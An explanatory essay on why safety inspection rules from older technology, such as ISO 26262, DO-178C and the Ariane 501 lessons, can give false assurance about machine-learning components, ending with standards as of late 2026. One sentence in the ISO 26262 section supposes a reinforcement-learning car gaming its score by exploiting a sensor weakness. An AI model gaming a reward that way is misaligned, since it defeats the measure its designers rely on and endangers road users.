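# Inspection Rules Inherited from Older Technology and the False Assurance They Can Give About AI

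## What a passed inspection shows, and when it shows nothing

An inspection regime is a set of rules for deciding whether a product is safe enough to use. Regulators write some of these rules into law, and standards bodies publish others that companies adopt. An inspector cannot measure safety directly, so the rules list things the inspector can check: the car stops within a set distance, no current leaks from the casing of a device, a second engineer has read the program. Each item is a criterion, made up of a property and a way of checking it. If the product meets the criteria, the inspector approves it, and patients, passengers or bank customers who never see the list rely on the result.

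Regulators and companies often approve artificial intelligence (AI) systems under rules written for older technology, such as medical hardware, hand-written software, cars with human drivers or banks' statistical models. A set of rules applied to AI in this way is an inherited regime. Inheriting rules makes sense because new ones take years to write and old ones hold the lessons of past accidents. But every criterion also rests on built-in assumptions, which are facts about the older technology that the criterion relies on without stating them. For example, testing a few bolts is a sound way to judge a whole batch if the machine made them all alike, but the inspection form omits this condition because nobody in a bolt factory needs to be told. When the technology changes, the assumption may become false while the criterion stays on the list, and inspectors can go on ticking it. The result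 is false assurance, which is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence warrants.

The largest change with AI is where a system's behaviour comes from. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes an instruction, for instance to close a valve when the pressure passes a certain level, and a colleague can read it and compare it with what the designers wanted. A machine-learning component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written instructions. Engineers choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable values and run examples through it, such as photographs of skin, each labelled with a diagnosis. A training procedure then adjusts the values until the outputs come close to the right answers. Engineers write the code for the formula and the training, but that code can look much the same whether the component ends up recognising tumours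 or traffic signs. What the component does depends on the values, which nobody wrote, and nobody can simply read them to find out what it will do in a given case.

Models trained on examples are characteristically vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. If the doctors who took the skin photographs tended to lay a ruler beside the moles that worried them, a model can score well by detecting rulers and then do badly in a clinic where nobody uses one. Older machines also fail outside the conditions they were designed for, and safety engineers have long limited their claims to those conditions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a safety case, the kind of written justification that UK regulation requires for nuclear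 energy, as one that holds "for a given application in a defined operating environment". But the developers of a machine-learning component may not know where that environment ends. They would not think to list rulers as a condition of use, because they never decided that rulers should matter.

### Five things that can happen to a criterion

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose that on the old pump, a nurse sets a dial to the rate the doctor ordered, and a short hand-written program converts the setting into a motor speed. The new pump has no dial. A machine-learning component, which the manufacturer trained on the records of past patients, sets the rate from the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. An inspector then checks the new pump using the list written for the old one.

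Some of the criteria still work. The inspector measures whether current leaks from the casing, and the measurement means what it always meant, since a shock from the casing has nothing to do with how the pump arrives at a rate. For other criteria the purpose holds but the method must change. The old list requires a reviewer to find the line of the program that caps the dose and to confirm that the cap is right. A cap is as desirable as ever, but the trained component contains no such line, and the reviewer has to reach the same end by another route, perhaps by asking for a small hand-written program that blocks any rate above the limit. Then there are criteria that plainly do not apply. Nobody can check whether the marks on the dial are legible when there is no dial. (Researchers who went through the main car-software standard item by item have counted the techniques that drop out for machine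 learning in this manner.)

The old list also has the inspector run the pump through twenty reference cases and compare the flow with a printed table. This was a good test for the old pump because the same few lines of arithmetic governed every setting, so a pump that was right at twenty points was very probably right between them. The new pump may also get all twenty cases right, but a trained component can be right about twenty typical patients and badly wrong about a feverish child. This is an uninformative pass, where the inspector can carry out the check and the system passes it, but a dangerous system would pass about as often as a safe one.

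Finally, no item on the list covers whether the rate suits the patient. The old rules did not need one, because a doctor and a nurse took care of that. For the new pump, it is a missing criterion, meaning a hazard that the old rules left out because something or someone else dealt with it. Driverless cars have a similar gap, because the rules for cars assumed a licensed driver and included no driving test for the vehicle.

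Only uninformative passes and missing criteria go unnoticed. When a criterion needs a new method, the inspector finds that the old procedure can't be carried out, and when a criterion doesn't apply, its entry on the form is left blank. In both cases somebody has to decide what to do, and may decide badly, but at least knows that a decision is needed. An uninformative pass, however, gets the same tick as a pass on a criterion that still works, and a missing criterion leaves no mark because the form has no box for it.

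A method that must change differs only slightly from one that produces an uninformative pass. The difference is whether the inspector can still physically carry out the old procedure. If that is impossible, the problem comes to light. Otherwise, the inspector may well carry out the procedure and complete the file, even though the check does not serve its purpose. The criteria that fit AI worst are therefore not the most dangerous, because inspectors cannot perform those checks and so cannot misuse them.

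### How much a pass should change a belief

The harm an uninformative pass does depends on how much weight people give it, which can be quantified. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety arguments for the most capable AI models generally end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This leaves the decision-maker unsure how far to believe the claim. The paper's answer is, in part, to express the degree of belief as a probability. One can then also calculate a check's probative value, which is how much its result should change a reasonable person's belief about safety.

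The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Let P be the belief, before the check, that a system is safe. Let *a* be the share of safe systems that pass and *b* the share of unsafe systems that pass. After a pass, the belief should be

P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b).

In a hypothetical example, an inspector believes before the inspection that a system has an 80% chance of being safe, and safe systems pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be safe and 200 unsafe.

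| | Informative check | Uninformative check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe systems that pass | 10% | 90% |
| Safe systems that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 20 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Belief in safety after a pass | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Belief in safety after a fail | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Suppose 800 of 1,000 systems are safe, and 760 of those pass inspection. If 10% of the unsafe systems also pass, 760 of the 780 passed systems are safe, so a pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 0.8 to about 0.97. If a change of technology raises that 10% to 90%, 940 systems pass, 180 of them unsafe, and a pass raises the probability only to about 0.81. Yet the procedure and the word "pass" are the same as before, so someone who trained on the older technology will still believe 0.97. The gap between 0.97 and 0.81 is the false assurance. In the extreme case, the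 inspection has no criterion for a hazard, so safe and unsafe systems pass at the same rate and a pass should not change the belief about that hazard at all.

With the uninformative inspection, the overall pass rate rises from 78% to 94%, so a regulator who watches only pass rates would think the industry was improving. Adding more checks of the same quality helps very little. Even if their errors were independent, which is a generous assumption, it would take forty-two uninformative passes to provide as much evidence as one informative pass. The gap also widens when people know less at the outset. With a prior belief of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the informative pass supports a belief of about 0.90 and the uninformative one about 0.51. People usually know least about new technologies, so false assurance will tend to be largest where an inspection would have been most useful.

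Hardly anyone knows what share of unsafe systems pass inspection. Estimating it requires running the inspection on systems with known defects. Ordinary experience is a poor substitute because makers complain at once when a safe product fails, but nobody notices the mistake when an unsafe product passes and goes into use.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance of safety. ("Probative" is a legal term for evidence that tends to prove something.) They distinguish it from other phenomena and collect historical examples, with their characteristics and causes. They find it both in retrospective accident investigations and in daily safety work, and they want their account to help people examine the probative value of their current safety activities. That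 emphasis on current activities seems right, because a check can be blind for years without appearing in any accident report if every system that passes it happens to be safe. A single dangerous system that passes also doesn't prove that a check is blind. The informative check in the table passes 20 unsafe systems, and an investigator who looked at any one of them might wrongly dismiss the check.

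An uninformative pass is therefore probative blindness at the level of a single criterion. Inheriting rules from an older technology can cause it, and engineers had made this mistake long before anyone applied such rules to AI.

### Ariane 501

Ariane 5, the European rocket that succeeded Ariane 4, made its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. It flew normally until about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, then veered off its path, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement in space and send the figures to the main computer. Their design, and especially their software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which had flown without any such failure.

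One part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about forty seconds of flight, so that after a late hold in the countdown the launch team could restart without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality, presumably because they did not like to change software that worked. The software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value could not grow that large in the time available. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which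 ran identical software, also shut down and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had searched the code for conversions that could fail, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or well within their margins. For the horizontal value on Ariane 4, that was true in practice. The software's safety therefore depended on a built-in assumption about the older rocket. The project partners had agreed to this assumption, but the source code contained no justification for it, and Lions observes that the amount of documentation obscured it from outside reviewers, though nobody meant to hide it.

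The units then went through a long series of tests. The supplier tested them rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required, and these criteria had transferred well. But no test put the units through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, a missing criterion in the terms used above, because the partners had jointly agreed to leave that trajectory out of the specification.

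The simulations of complete flights were a second opportunity. They included much of the real equipment but not the inertial units, which the project had decided in 1992 to replace with software models. One reason was that the units already counted as fully qualified, so an earlier pass helped justify leaving out the test that would have mattered. Lions accepts that the arguments for the decision were technically valid, but still finds "a definite risk" in treating critical equipment as validated by its own earlier qualification or by its previous use on Ariane 4.

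The backup unit is the clearest example in the story of an uninformative pass. Two working units with an automatic switch between them protect very well against random hardware failures, which seldom strike both at once. Lions finds that the culture of the Ariane programme was to address only failures of that kind, and that its engineers assumed software was correct until it was shown to be at fault. A second identical unit gives no protection against a design error in the software. A rocket with the error met the backup requirement exactly as well as one without the error, and the hardware in both units was still working when they switched themselves off.

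Engineers could have run a better test by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight. Lions concludes that this would have exposed the failure. After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events. The board recommended that the project identify all implicit assumptions in the code and in the documents that justify it, and that outside reviewers weigh the substance of the arguments "rather than check that verifications have been made".

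With hand-written software, that advice is laborious but feasible, since the unprotected conversion was visible in the code. A machine-learning component is harder to review because it comes to depend on certain conditions through its training data, and there may be no line of code that a reviewer could check against the new conditions.

### Reasonable errors and hindsight

The Ariane engineers had the trajectory and could have used it. In other accidents, it is much less clear that anybody could have known better. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) proposes the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because a technological assumption proves false, even though there were reasonable and logical grounds for holding it. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant.

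Boeing had tested for this kind of failure. Its engineers pressurised and depressurised half a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's planned life, and found no major cracks. They also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section to confirm that a tear would stay below the design limit of 40 inches. The results matched the calculations. But the fuselage in the fatigue test was new, had sound bonding between its metal sheets and stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air, and imperfect bonding let salt water seep between the sheets. Tiny cracks along a line of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the reinforcing straps to stop.

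Any test has to simplify the world, and engineers decide what to leave out using the same theories that guided the design. If a theory is wrong, the test may be wrong in the same place, and a pass will then reinforce the mistake. Downer (2019) argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that nobody can be certain a test represents the real world, because testers can control only a finite number of the potentially infinite factors that might matter.

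One of Downer's cases involves inspection practices that suited an older technology. In the late 1990s, a German company altered a common bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. By Downer's account, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed such organisms on assumptions better suited to chemicals, and its initial laboratory tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into soil with living micro-organisms and wheat plants, and the plants died within two weeks. Scientists disagree about how close the world came to a disaster. The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, and a group of scientists objected that her testimony went beyond the published evidence. Whoever is right, a test in sterile soil cannot reveal a danger that comes from an organism's effect on the life in the soil.

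If every test leaves something out, an investigator can always find the omission after an accident and say the check could not have caught the fault. Downer recognises this problem. Flight 243 looks full of early warnings in retrospect, but he argues that they need not have stood out beforehand from the ordinary messiness of a working technology. He also admits that people who were at fault could use the idea of an epistemic accident as an excuse, and he offers no simple rule for telling them from the blameless. He does not think that most accidents are of this type. His main example is itself open to argument, since the US accident investigators faulted the airline's maintenance programme, and he presents it more as an illustration than as proof.

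Hindsight is therefore a good reason to be careful with the word "blind", but the word is still useful. How informative a check is depends on how often unsafe systems would pass it. One can investigate this before anything goes wrong by imagining or building a system with the defect and working out whether the check's result would change. This could have been done for Ariane before the accident. The simulations of complete flights followed the new trajectory, but they used software models in place of the inertial units, and no test put a real unit through that trajectory. A unit that failed on that trajectory would therefore have produced the same test results as one that worked, and anybody who compared the test plans with the flight plan could have seen this. For the Boeing tests, the same exercise required knowledge about cracks and corrosion that, if Downer is right, nobody yet had.

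AI systems under inherited regimes seem to lie somewhere between the two. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more likely in highly innovative systems. In his 2019 chapter, he attributes much of civil aviation's safety to tens of millions of flights in very similar aircraft, which taught engineers lessons that still held for the next design. An old criterion's value as evidence comes partly from that kind of experience, and a change of technology can remove that part. Nobody can list in advance every factor that will matter to a machine-learning component. But an inspector already knows that the new product has no written rule for its decisions, or no driver, and can check which of the old criteria depended on one.

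## Clause-by-clause readings of car and aircraft software standards

Engineers can judge whether an old standard suits a new technology before a product is finished. For each requirement, they can ask whether a developer could still meet it and whether meeting it would still do any good. The Ariane inquiry board called for a similar search for implicit assumptions. Researchers have read ISO 26262, a software standard for cars, and DO-178C, one for aircraft, in this way. The editions they read date from 2011, before neural networks became the usual way for computers to recognise objects in images.

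Both standards regulate how people develop software more than how well the result performs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the principle behind ISO 26262, which is that developers who work with enough rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Nobody has to measure how often the finished program fails. That makes sense for carefully written code, which should fail too rarely for testers to count the failures. Developers of a machine-learning component, however, expect it to make errors and routinely measure its error rate.

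### How ISO 26262 sets the level of rigour

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list the ways a system could malfunction and hurt someone, then rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability reflects how likely the people involved are to react in time to avoid harm. A hazard gets C1 if at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

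A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough. Here are three hypothetical hazards, with plausible ratings:

| Malfunction | Severity and exposure | With a driver | With nobody driving |
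|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping system tugs gently at the wheel on a motorway | S3, E4 | C1, level B | C3, level D |
| Car creeps forward while parking | S1, E3 | C1, no level | C3, level A |
| Steering swings hard towards oncoming traffic | S3, E4 | C3, level D | C3, level D |

When nobody is driving, the analyst may still take into account that pedestrians and other road users might get out of the way. But a cautious analyst will rate most hazards C3. The level then rises by up to two steps, and the developers have to work more rigorously. The old criterion works well so far, because removing the driver changes the rating in the safe direction.

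However, C3 is the highest level on the scale, and it covers both a malfunction that 85% of drivers could handle and one that nobody could, so the steering hazard gets the same level with or without a driver. Controllability also concerns only the response to malfunctions. Drivers slow down near a school and stop when a police officer waves, but the rating has never covered these tasks because they involve no malfunction. Changing C1 to C3 does not add the missing criteria for them.

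A car that keeps its driver may be the harder case. The C1 rating for the lane-keeping system depends on a driver who is watching the road. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, warn that drivers can become complacent when they think the automation is smarter than it is, and that growing automation can erode the skills they need to step in. If so, the hazard belongs in C2 or C3. But an analyst who rates it with alert volunteers on a test track will still arrive at C1, and nothing on the form will look wrong. (Crash investigators have since described drivers who had stopped paying attention.)

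The integrity level determines which development techniques ISO recommends, and how strongly. For example, ISO makes no recommendation about running independent channels in parallel at levels A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. The techniques follow the V model, a standard picture of software engineering. Down the left arm of the V, engineers write safety requirements for the software, divide it into an architecture of components, and design and code the smallest components, called units. Up the right arm, they test each unit, then the units working together, then the whole program against the safety requirements. Reviewers can check each step on the left against the document above it, and each test on the right checks the software against a document on the left.

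### Sorting the techniques

Salay and colleagues found five areas of ISO 26262 where a machine-learning component needs different treatment from other software. One was the list of techniques in the part on software. They counted 75 techniques and sorted the 34 that apply to software units into three groups. They assumed that machine learning would replace only units and that programmers would still write the architecture connecting them.

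Developers can use one group of techniques unchanged. Most of these are "black box" techniques, which deal only with inputs and outputs, such as testing with extreme values or guessing from experience where errors may lie. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a program to see how it responds, also belongs to this group, because they can cut a neural network's connections or change its weights (the values adjusted during training). Another group needs adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, a programmer leads colleagues through the code, but nobody can follow a network's weights that way. The remaining techniques, about 40% (roughly 14 of the 34), do not apply. One is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a trained model.

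About 40% of the techniques do not apply, whether one counts all of them or only the more strongly recommended ones. The share varies more by integrity level. A large proportion of the highly recommended techniques apply directly, but most of these are for the lower levels, so the list helps a developer at level D less than the average suggests.

The 40% does not measure danger. For example, a developer who cannot check variable names knows the check is missing and loses little, because the rule exists to help people read code. Salay and colleagues propose that ISO rewrite such requirements to state their intent, so that a developer could satisfy the naming rule with any accepted way of making an implementation clearer.

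The techniques that carry over unchanged deserve more suspicion, since any of them could now produce uninformative passes. One of these is testing with extreme values. If a braking program takes the car's speed as input, a tester tries zero, the top speed and the values on either side of each threshold, because programmers often make mistakes there. A pedestrian detector takes an image made up of many thousands of numbers. The tester can try an all-black image and an all-white one and record two passes, but there is little reason to expect the detector's mistakes to cluster at those extremes.

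Salay and Czarnecki went on to assess every requirement in the software part, this time counting 83 methods. They calculated how many of the verification methods (reviews and analyses of a design) and testing methods survive under two conditions. For each integrity level *a*, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where the sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. C is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not, and R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four levels, the scores are:

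| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the program | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot understand the program | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural network that detects pedestrians probably meets both conditions, because it has no full specification and nobody can read it. The study gives no score for the two conditions combined, but that score can't exceed the lower figure in each column, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

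The 0.97 also calls for caution because it seems to include three methods that measure how much of a unit's code the tests have exercised. The study lists about 26 testing methods, so excluding all three would have brought the score nearer 0.9. Engineers can certainly perform these measurements on a neural network, but the aviation studies give a strong reason to doubt that the results mean anything.

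### Functions that nobody can fully specify

The V model works only if each unit has a complete specification to check it against. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argue that a training set cannot serve as one. A specification such as "close the valve whenever the pressure exceeds a certain value" covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a set of labelled photographs covers only the photographs in it. The set may not be representative, and even if it is, it may contain few examples of the most dangerous situations, because these tend to be rare. Training doesn't count as verification either, because a model's agreement with the examples it was trained on is not independent evidence that it is right.

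Perhaps nobody could write the missing specification. Defining a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child crouching to pick up a ball, and each correction leads to another exception. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules can only partly define such human categories, and that examples have to supply the rest. On this view, the lack of a specification is the reason for using machine learning, not a sign of carelessness. They suggest that ISO could require conventional programming wherever a full specification is possible.

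Engineers can still specify some parts of the task. They can require the car to identify pedestrians, and trace this requirement to the hazard of hitting one. They can specify what the training data must contain. They can also add partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. This rule only removes false alarms and doesn't help find pedestrians the detector has missed. For the higher integrity levels, Salay and colleagues doubt that better data alone could make the error rate low enough. They would require protection against the remaining errors, such as a second detector with a different model and training set, or a fixed range of safe actions that the component must choose from.

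Inspectors can easily overlook the specification problem because the file can look complete, with a requirement, a data set and a test result above the required score. But the test set is another collection of examples, and if it includes no wheelchair users, a detector that cannot recognize them will pass as easily as one that can. The pass is then uninformative about wheelchair users, and an inspector cannot tell this from the requirement ("identify pedestrians") or the test score.

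The V model also depends on dividing software into units. Some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, an approach called end-to-end learning. Even if researchers can find parts with distinct functions inside such a network, slightly different training data may rearrange them. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning.

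Their remaining objection is that ISO 26262 defines a "hazard" as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning ...". A driver who stops watching the road because the steering works so well is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. A detector that misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing is harder to classify. It may be doing exactly what its training produced, and without a specification it is unclear what would count as a malfunction. They recommend broadening the definition to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact.

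The old definition covers some of the unusual problems in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. A car trained this way to keep its distance might learn to avoid penalties by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it no longer registers how close it is. The cause is a badly designed score, which Salay and colleagues treat as an ordinary fault that existing procedures cover. They also conclude that the analysis of failures needs no change, since a trained component fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input.

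### Meeting the aircraft standard at its lowest demanding level

DO-178C sorts airborne software into levels by the effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Unlike in the car standard, A is the strictest. Developers must meet a list of objectives for each level from A to D, and the list gets shorter towards D. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) went through the objectives for a neural network that engineers train during development and do not change afterwards, and found three conflicts.

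The developer must be able to trace each piece of source code to the requirement it fulfils, and each requirement to its code. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. The developer must also review the low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write the code, for accuracy and consistency. A human reviewer cannot make sense of a trained network that replaces these instructions.

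The third conflict is structural coverage. Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that the tests miss may contain a function that nobody asked for, or may show that the tests are incomplete. But a neural network's code is mostly simple arithmetic that runs the same way for every input, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Experiments have confirmed that a single test can exercise all of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet the coverage objectives but that the results do not represent what the network does.

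Reading the standard is enough to show that passing the coverage check is uninformative. The developer cannot meet the traceability objective because they cannot produce the required links, but anyone can run the coverage tool, get 100% and put the result in the file.

Dmitriev and colleagues limited themselves to level D because it has no objectives for structural coverage or low-level requirements. They wanted a route that companies could use without waiting years for new rules. In their approach, engineers train the network as part of designing the larger system, then hand it to the software team as low-level requirements to turn into code. At level D nobody has to trace or review low-level requirements, so the conflicts disappear.

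One could object that this satisfies the standard by how it classifies the network. The network could also count as a file of parameters, like a configuration table, and DO-178C requires developers at level D to show that such files are correct and complete. For a large network, developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from its weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible, so they do not treat the weights as a parameter file. The same network, with the same flaws, can therefore comply or fail depending on its label. In their defence, the method follows an existing aviation practice for software generated from models, and level D is for functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

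*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* then applies the method to the Runway Sign Classifier, a hypothetical system that uses a camera and a neural network to find airport signs while an aircraft taxis. In the level D version, the system reads the signs aloud to a pilot, who can see them anyway and remains in control. A version that brakes automatically if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign would be level C, and one that steers an aircraft with no pilot would be level B or A. The network could be identical in all three versions, because the level depends on what a failure would cause.

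The researchers trained and tested the network mainly on 500 flight-simulator images covering four airports, and added about 50 frames from online videos filmed in cockpits. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images, against a requirement of 95%. The researchers addressed eight of the eleven development and verification objectives at level D. They left out the three on software architecture, loading the code and compatibility with the target computer because these raise no special problems for machine learning. Two of the eight were met automatically because one document served as both the system requirements and the high-level software requirements.

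The study shows that the paperwork is feasible, but it offers little evidence about the network itself, and an inspector who checked only the objectives would not notice the gap. Even if the network succeeded on 50 independent real images, its true success rate could be as low as 94% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is below the requirement, and frames from the same video are not independent. The researchers say that they meant to demonstrate the concept, not to test exhaustively, and they note that current certification practice does not prescribe a ratio of real to simulated test images. They also chose the figures in the requirements arbitrarily.

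The choice of measure has a similar weakness. The study defines "precision" as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. Most specialists call this recall, and it ignores false alarms. A network that reported signs everywhere would fail on a separate set of difficult images, which includes objects with text that are not signs. A network that never reported anything would pass that set but fail the main test. Each test therefore partly makes up for the other's weakness, but this depends on how the team designed them, and the objectives would not have required that design.

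### Two networks and a monitor

At level C, developers can no longer avoid the conflicts by classification. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and three colleagues changed the system's design by adding a second neural network of a different type and a safety monitor, a conventional program that compares the two networks' outputs. If the networks report different kinds of sign, or if the locations they report overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This allows the system to meet level C while each network needs to meet only level D.

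The researchers met 14 of the 23 additional objectives they analysed directly. They covered another four, on testing the final code, by testing the network model. They used the two-network design to justify the remaining five, which include the objectives on tracing low-level requirements and on structural coverage. The safety argument therefore relies on this design without resolving the conflicts found in the earlier analysis.

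The strength of that argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. The Runway Sign Classifier improves on Ariane 501, whose backup unit was identical to the primary. Its requirements call for the two networks to have different network types, programming languages, hardware, data sets and developers, and the training images came from different flight simulators. But the data specification names the same three airports and the same kinds of weather for both networks. A situation missing from that specification may well be missing from both training sets, and the networks could then be wrong at the same time.

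The study measures how closely the networks agree but does not report how often both are wrong. The researchers set the monitor's threshold at an overlap of 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless shutdowns, but it does not establish how many errors get through. An inspector would want a test on images where at least one network is known to fail before accepting the five justified objectives with confidence.

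### From misfit to harm

These studies cannot show whether anyone has been misled or hurt, because one analyses a hypothetical runway system and the other analyses the text of a car software standard. Neither has data on whether companies use the old techniques to claim compliance for trained components, or whether inspectors accept such claims. A company might run a coverage test that it knows is meaningless and rely instead on millions of kilometres of road trials. Its file would contain an uninformative pass, but nobody inside the company would be falsely assured by it.

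The classifications are also judgements by small teams, and a different team might move a technique from "adapt" to "does not apply". The percentages give each technique the same weight, or at most double weight for a high recommendation, although one good test may matter more than ten naming rules. They are best used to decide where to look. To address the conflict over coverage, researchers later measured how networks with known defects perform.

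The readings support the conclusion that, in both industries, the old rules fit trained components best at the levels where a failure would do the least damage. In aviation, this protects people as long as companies keep such components at level D. The Runway Sign Classifier shows the pressure to move them to higher levels, since its designers plan to address the fully autonomous version next.

### The repaired standards in late 2026

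Standards bodies have accepted much of this criticism, and several replacements and supplements now exist or are close to publication. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning harm that occurs without a malfunction, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot cope with low sun. Engineers look for situations that trigger such limitations and try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. This fills the gap in the definition of a hazard. However, when Salay and Czarnecki examined the draft in 2018, they noted that it relied on hazard analysis and vehicle tests and had no counterpart to ISO 26262's requirements for developing the software.

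In December 2024, ISO addressed AI components more directly in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The document covers AI systems in mass-produced road vehicles and includes "output insufficiencies" among the causes of danger, so a component can be at fault even if its code has no bugs. It describes properties that developers can use to build a safety argument, mainly for machine learning, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. By February 2026, ISO had already marked the document for revision.

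UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, with evidence for each claim, rather than a list of techniques. It gives developers long lists of things to consider, including tasks that a driver used to do, and an independent assessor reviews the result. Because UL 4600 sets no score that a vehicle must reach, it is harder to pass by following procedures that do nothing for safety, but more depends on the assessor, who has to notice when a well-organised argument rests on weak evidence.

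In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, partly with the Swiss company Daedalean. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe how it turns the V-shaped development process into a W-shaped one. The process still starts with system requirements and ends with their verification. In between, developers collect and label data according to the requirements, choose the types of model and the measures of success, train the model and evaluate it on data not used in training. They then install it on the aircraft's hardware and check that it performs as it did on the development computers. Finally, an independent check covers whether the team used the data correctly throughout and whether the data are complete and representative.

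The W-shaped process replaces the trace from requirement to line of code with a trace from requirement to data. This partly solves the specification problem, because an inspector can now ask why the data contain no wheelchair users or no snow. But inspectors may still not think to ask about a feature that nobody considered relevant, such as the rulers beside the moles. Dmitriev and colleagues compared EASA's 2023 guidance with the level C objectives and found no counterpart to the objectives on structural coverage of the code or on tracing low-level requirements. EASA thus seems to have left out the checks that do not work for neural networks. They also found no equivalent to the review of test procedures, which they flagged as a possible gap.

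EASA's approach is not yet binding. In November 2025 the agency published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet replied to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. EASA (2026) reports that it also released a third version of its guidance for consultation in June, with additions that include reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic).

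The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), whose stated purpose was to understand how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

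The committee opened a draft of the standard itself, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

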